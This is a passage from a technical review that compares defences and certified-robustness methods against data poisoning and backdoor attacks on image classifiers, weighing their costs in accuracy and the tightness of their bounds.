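Reducing the attack's success to 1% or less lowered accuracy by 1.8 points at the smaller ε and 4 points at the larger one, although the attack alone barely affected accuracy. The results at ε = 16/255 come from only 20 poisoned datasets. All these models trained for 40 passes through the data. Without a defence, training for 200 passes raised the attack's success at ε = 8/255 from 25% to 45%, so a full training run might need a stronger defence, which would lower accuracy further.

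Ordinary adversarial training is less reliable against targeted attacks. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) tried it with a radius of 4/255 in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*. It reduced the success of gradient matching to 2%, but accuracy was only 66.5%. Against the Bullseye attack on a pre-trained network, it kept accuracy at 90.3%, but the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. The 66.5% is well below what Tao and colleagues got with twice the radius, so much of the accuracy loss in that case probably comes from the training routine.

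### How a cluster of poisons gains influence

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, argues that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The argument uses kernel ridge regression, which is a good model of very wide neural networks. It scores a new input x by comparing it with every training example:

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + … + aₙk(x, xₙ)

The kernel k measures similarity, and training chooses the weights a₁ to aₙ. A ridge penalty of strength c keeps the weights small.

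Suppose an attacker adds m poisons that are nearly identical, all with the same false label y, and that no other example matters much near them. By symmetry, they all get the same weight a. If each has a similarity of 1 to the others and to itself, training sets a so that ma + ca = y, and their total weight is

ma = ym/(c + m)

For y = 1 and c = 100, the total weight is 0.09 with 10 poisons, 0.50 with 100 and 0.91 with 1,000, and it never reaches 1. The first few poisons contribute almost equally, but once the model's output is close to the false label, the remaining error is small and further poisons add little.

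The score of a triggered test input changes by this total weight times the input's similarity to the poisons. Granziol measures similarity with the kernel exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. The score therefore forms a bell-shaped hill around the poisons.

Some defences look for inputs around which the loss curves sharply. In Granziol's analysis, the poisons add curvature equal to the squared slope of the hill, which is

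(d²/ℓ⁴) × (change in score)²

With ℓ = 1 and a total weight of 1, poisons at distance 1 from a test input change its score by 0.61, and the curvature is 0.37. At distance 0.1, the change is 0.995 and the curvature only 0.01, because the score change is near its maximum there and varies little with position. An attack whose triggered inputs nearly coincide with the poisons can therefore be very effective and leave little curvature to detect.

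Granziol calls such attacks "provably spectrally undetectable", which is too strong. The full curvature has a second term, the model's error at the input times the rate at which the slope of the model's output changes. That rate isn't zero at a peak in the output, so the term is small only if the model already fits the label used in the calculation. It would be small for a poison with its false label, but not for a triggered image with its true label. The result also applies only to filters that measure curvature.

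Measurements on a CIFAR-10 network support the idea that the inputs nearly coincide. For the nine classes that the attacker wanted the model to mistake for a tenth, the average representation of clean images was between 5.1 and 6.2 units from the tenth class's average. Adding the trigger reduced this distance to between 1.1 and 1.8. But Granziol doesn't estimate ℓ for this network, so it isn't clear that these distances are small enough for the curvature to vanish.

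### Penalising steep slopes

Granziol's defence adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A backdoor works only if a small trigger changes the model's output a lot, and the penalty discourages such steep changes. The penalty acts roughly like a larger ℓ, which makes the model's outputs for nearby inputs more similar.

Suppose two training examples have similarity s and the ridge penalty c is 0.1. If their labels are opposite, the error on each is 0.1/(1.1 − s), which rises from 0.17 to 0.5 as s goes from 0.5 to 0.9. If their labels are the same, the error is 0.1/(1.1 + s), which falls from 0.063 to 0.05. Smoothing therefore hurts the fit only where similar inputs have different labels. This happens with a poisoned image and its clean original, but also with two similar, correctly labeled images from different classes,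 so the penalty weakens both the backdoor and the fit to clean data.

Granziol tested the penalty on 110-layer networks, using CIFAR images, about 2% of which had a small L-shaped trigger. The table gives results after 90 and 450 passes through the data.

| Penalty strength | Accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
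| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 passes, the strongest penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy was 4 points lower than with the middle penalty. Longer training recovered those 4 points, but attack success rose back to 71%. This table offers little support for the paper's conclusion that longer training can give models that are both accurate and robust. At an attack success of about 82%, longer training improved accuracy by 1.4 points, but at about 71% it made no difference.

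### Is the loss unavoidable?

Granziol's theorem states that a stronger penalty reduces the model's effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how flexibly it can fit data, and increases its error on the training set. Neither effect necessarily lowers test accuracy, because a less flexible model is often more accurate on new data, especially if some training labels are wrong, as the poisons' labels are here. Part of the extra training error therefore comes from not fitting the poisons, which is what the defender wants.

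The proof in the paper's appendix also has a gap. It treats the penalty as an increase in ℓ and concludes that training error must always rise, but in the case above, two examples with the same label have a lower error when ℓ is larger.

The theorem is also about only one defence, so it doesn't prove that every defence must reduce accuracy. In the CIFAR experiments, a stronger penalty lowered test accuracy every time. That is good evidence of a trade-off for this penalty, but the mathematics doesn't justify calling the trade-off "unavoidable".

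### What a certificate proves

A certificate covers every attack within its stated budget (η, ε), known or unknown. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the model provably classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Real accuracy under attack can't be lower, but it can be much higher. If certified accuracy is 0%, the bound is vacuous: the method has failed to prove anything, but a successful attack may not exist.

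One way to get a certificate is to bound the results of every training run that the attacker could cause. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this with a lower and an upper limit for each of the model's parameters. Both limits start at the parameter's initial value. At each training step, the method computes the smallest and largest gradients that any permitted change to the data could produce, given any parameter values within the current limits, and widens the limits accordingly. If the model would give a test input the same label for all parameter values within the final limits, no attack within the budget can change that label.

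The limits can become far too wide, as the threshold example from earlier shows. With η = 5% and ε = 2, an attacker can move the threshold by at most 0.1 in either direction. Suppose the learner finds the threshold in small steps, each time moving its current value w a tenth of the way towards the average of all the training features:

new w = w − 0.1 × (w − average)

A larger w also makes the term in brackets larger, so errors in w shrink by a tenth at each step. Interval arithmetic bounds the two separately, combining the largest w with the smallest value of the bracket. No single training run has both, and the error bound grows by a tenth at each step instead.

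| Training steps | True range of the threshold | Range from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.07 | ±0.16 |
| 50 | ±0.10 | ±11.6 |

After 50 steps, the interval bounds can't certify a single realistic test input, although the worst real attack would raise clean error by only about 0.2 percentage points.

In experiments by Sosnin and colleagues, the bounds loosened as the number of poisons, ε, network size or training time increased. One test added a new class to a network that classifies retinal scans as normal or abnormal. With changes of more than 0.02 to about 500 of the 6,000 images in each batch, the guaranteed accuracy was lower than the network's accuracy before it had seen the new class. A backdoor trigger of size 0.009 on the test image brought certified accuracy below 50%, even with no poisoned training data.

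When ε is limited, this method doesn't change the training procedure, so the certificate itself doesn't reduce clean accuracy. But useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual, which may produce a worse model.

### Tighter and exact bounds

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) keeps the link between a parameter and its gradient. It writes each training step as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables record which of the network's units are active. A solver then finds the exact lowest and highest values each parameter can have after the step, which would give the true range in the threshold example.

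The table compares certified accuracy with that of FullCert, an earlier interval method by the same researchers. The attacker could change every training example by up to ε, so the rows with ε = 0 give clean accuracy.

| Dataset | ε | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons (artificial) | 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| | 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Breast cancer | 0 | 95% | 95% |
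| | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |
| Iris flowers | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| | 0.01 | 68% | 72% |
| | 0.02 | 64% | 68% |

On Two-Moons at ε = 0.01, FullCert guarantees 10 points less accuracy than MIBP-Cert under the same threat. This gap comes from FullCert's looser bounds, not from damage an attacker could do. Loose bounds may also explain some of the remaining drop on the breast cancer data, because MIBP-Cert still discards information between steps. It keeps a separate range for each parameter, and together these ranges allow combinations of values that no training run could produce.

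The method can also handle budgets that aren't distances, which suits categorical data. On a health survey of 714 older adults, Lorenz and colleagues allowed each missing answer to take any valid value. For 95.8% of test respondents, the model's prediction was provably the same however the missing answers were filled in. The method is computationally heavy because each training step requires solving two optimisation problems per parameter. With batches of 100, the solver explored 116 branches in the first two steps at ε = 0.01 and 174,552 at ε = 0.1.

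The 2026 paper by Sosnin and colleagues removes the remaining slack by writing training and testing as a single optimization problem. As the solver runs, it tracks the damage done by the best attack found so far, which someone could actually carry out, and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. These two numbers move towards each other, and when they meet, they equal the exact damage of the worst possible attack.

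So far this works only for very small problems. On an artificial dataset with 100 training examples and a linear model, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the best attack only when five or fewer labels were flipped. With more flips, it still gave a valid upper limit. On the same tasks, the older methods certified 0% accuracy. The exact results also assume that the attacker knows the model's initial parameters and the order of the training data, and that neither changes.

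### Certificates from noise

For image networks of ordinary size, certificates usually rely on random noise. Hong and colleagues add noise with standard deviation σ to every training image, then use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to clean the images up. They train a network on the result, repeat the whole process many times and let the networks vote. If a share p of them agree on a test image's label, the vote can't change as long as the attacker's total change to the training set is less than

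σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The idea is that small changes disappear among much larger random ones.

Adding more noise (a larger σ) directly increases the certified radius, but it also tends to make the networks less accurate and less likely to agree, which reduces the radius. The certified radius is 0.58 with σ = 0.25 and 99% agreement, but 0.25 with σ = 1 and 60% agreement. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy ranged from 92% with the least noise to 58% with the most.

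They also measured how well denoising stops real attacks, without the large vote that a certificate needs. The attacker altered 1% of the images, with ε = 16/255.

| Noise σ | Pre-trained network: accuracy | Bullseye success | Trained from scratch: accuracy | Gradient matching success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5% | 100% | 92.3% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 93.3% | 0% | 86.5% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 92.7% | 0% | 71.9% | 3% |
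| 0.5 | 90.8% | 1% | 46.0% | 9% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 0% | 41.3% | 7% |

A little noise stopped the attack on the pre-trained network with almost no loss of accuracy, but the same noise lowered the accuracy of networks trained from scratch by 6 points, and larger amounts made them nearly useless. The success rates of 7–9% in the last two rows probably don't reflect successful poisoning. A model that is wrong 54% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over nine classes, would predict the attacker's class 6% of the time even without poisoning.

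Pretraining the network on ImageNet reduced the accuracy loss. Accuracy rose from 71.9% to 79.0% at σ = 0.25 and from 46.0% to 67.7% at σ = 0.5. Hong and colleagues also tried training briefly on the possibly poisoned images before denoising them, and state that the guarantee still holds. The usual proof doesn't cover this case, because it requires that the network never sees the images without noise.

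### Limits on number as well as size

The radius in Hong and colleagues' certificate limits the combined change to all the images, so it can't use a separate limit on the number of poisons. Rose and Oprea (2026) set the two limits separately in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. They train each network on a small random sample of the data, with noise added to the features. Most samples contain few poisons, and the noise helps hide them.

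How well it hides them depends on ε. If a sample contains one poison, changing it by ε can alter the probability of any training outcome by at most

2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

With σ = 0.5, the value used for handwritten digits, this is 68 percentage points at ε = 1 and 95 at ε = 2, compared with 100 for an unlimited change. This fits Rose and Oprea's tests, where limiting ε to 1 made the guarantee much stronger but limiting it to 2 hardly helped. Doubling σ would compensate for doubling ε, but would also make the digits harder to recognise. For large ε, Rose and Oprea recommend adding no noise and relying on the random samples alone, in which case only η matters.

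Their method certified an accuracy of more than 45% against backdoors on handwritten 1s and 7s when 2% of the training data was poisoned, with ε = 1 for both the poisons and the test image. An older method that adds noise but trains on all the data certified nothing useful when more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned. A guarantee of 45% is still of little use with only two classes, since random guessing would be right half the time.

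### Certified and observed damage

In evasion, the best practical attacks on models protected by denoising do almost as much damage as the certificates allow. Hong and colleagues found an "extremely large gap" in poisoning between the damage attacks did and the damage the certificates allowed. The attacks did not reduce the model's accuracy, even at perturbation sizes for which they could certify nothing.

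The gap is easier to see per image. Rose and Oprea note, for the older noise method, that moving m poisons by ε each gives a total change of √m × ε in the Euclidean norm. If 500 poisons share a certified radius of 0.58 equally, each can move by only 0.026. The attacks that Hong and colleagues tested under this norm moved each image by at least 3.5, more than a hundred times as far.

Hong and colleagues give two possible explanations, that the certificates are too loose or that current attacks are too weak, and both may be true. The certificate has to allow for every possible change to the training images, including changes that no known method could find. The attacks were not designed to survive denoising, and one that was might do considerably better. Until someone builds such an attack or tightens the proof, a defender can't tell how much of the accuracy given up for a larger certified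 radius is needed to protect against attacks that could really happen.
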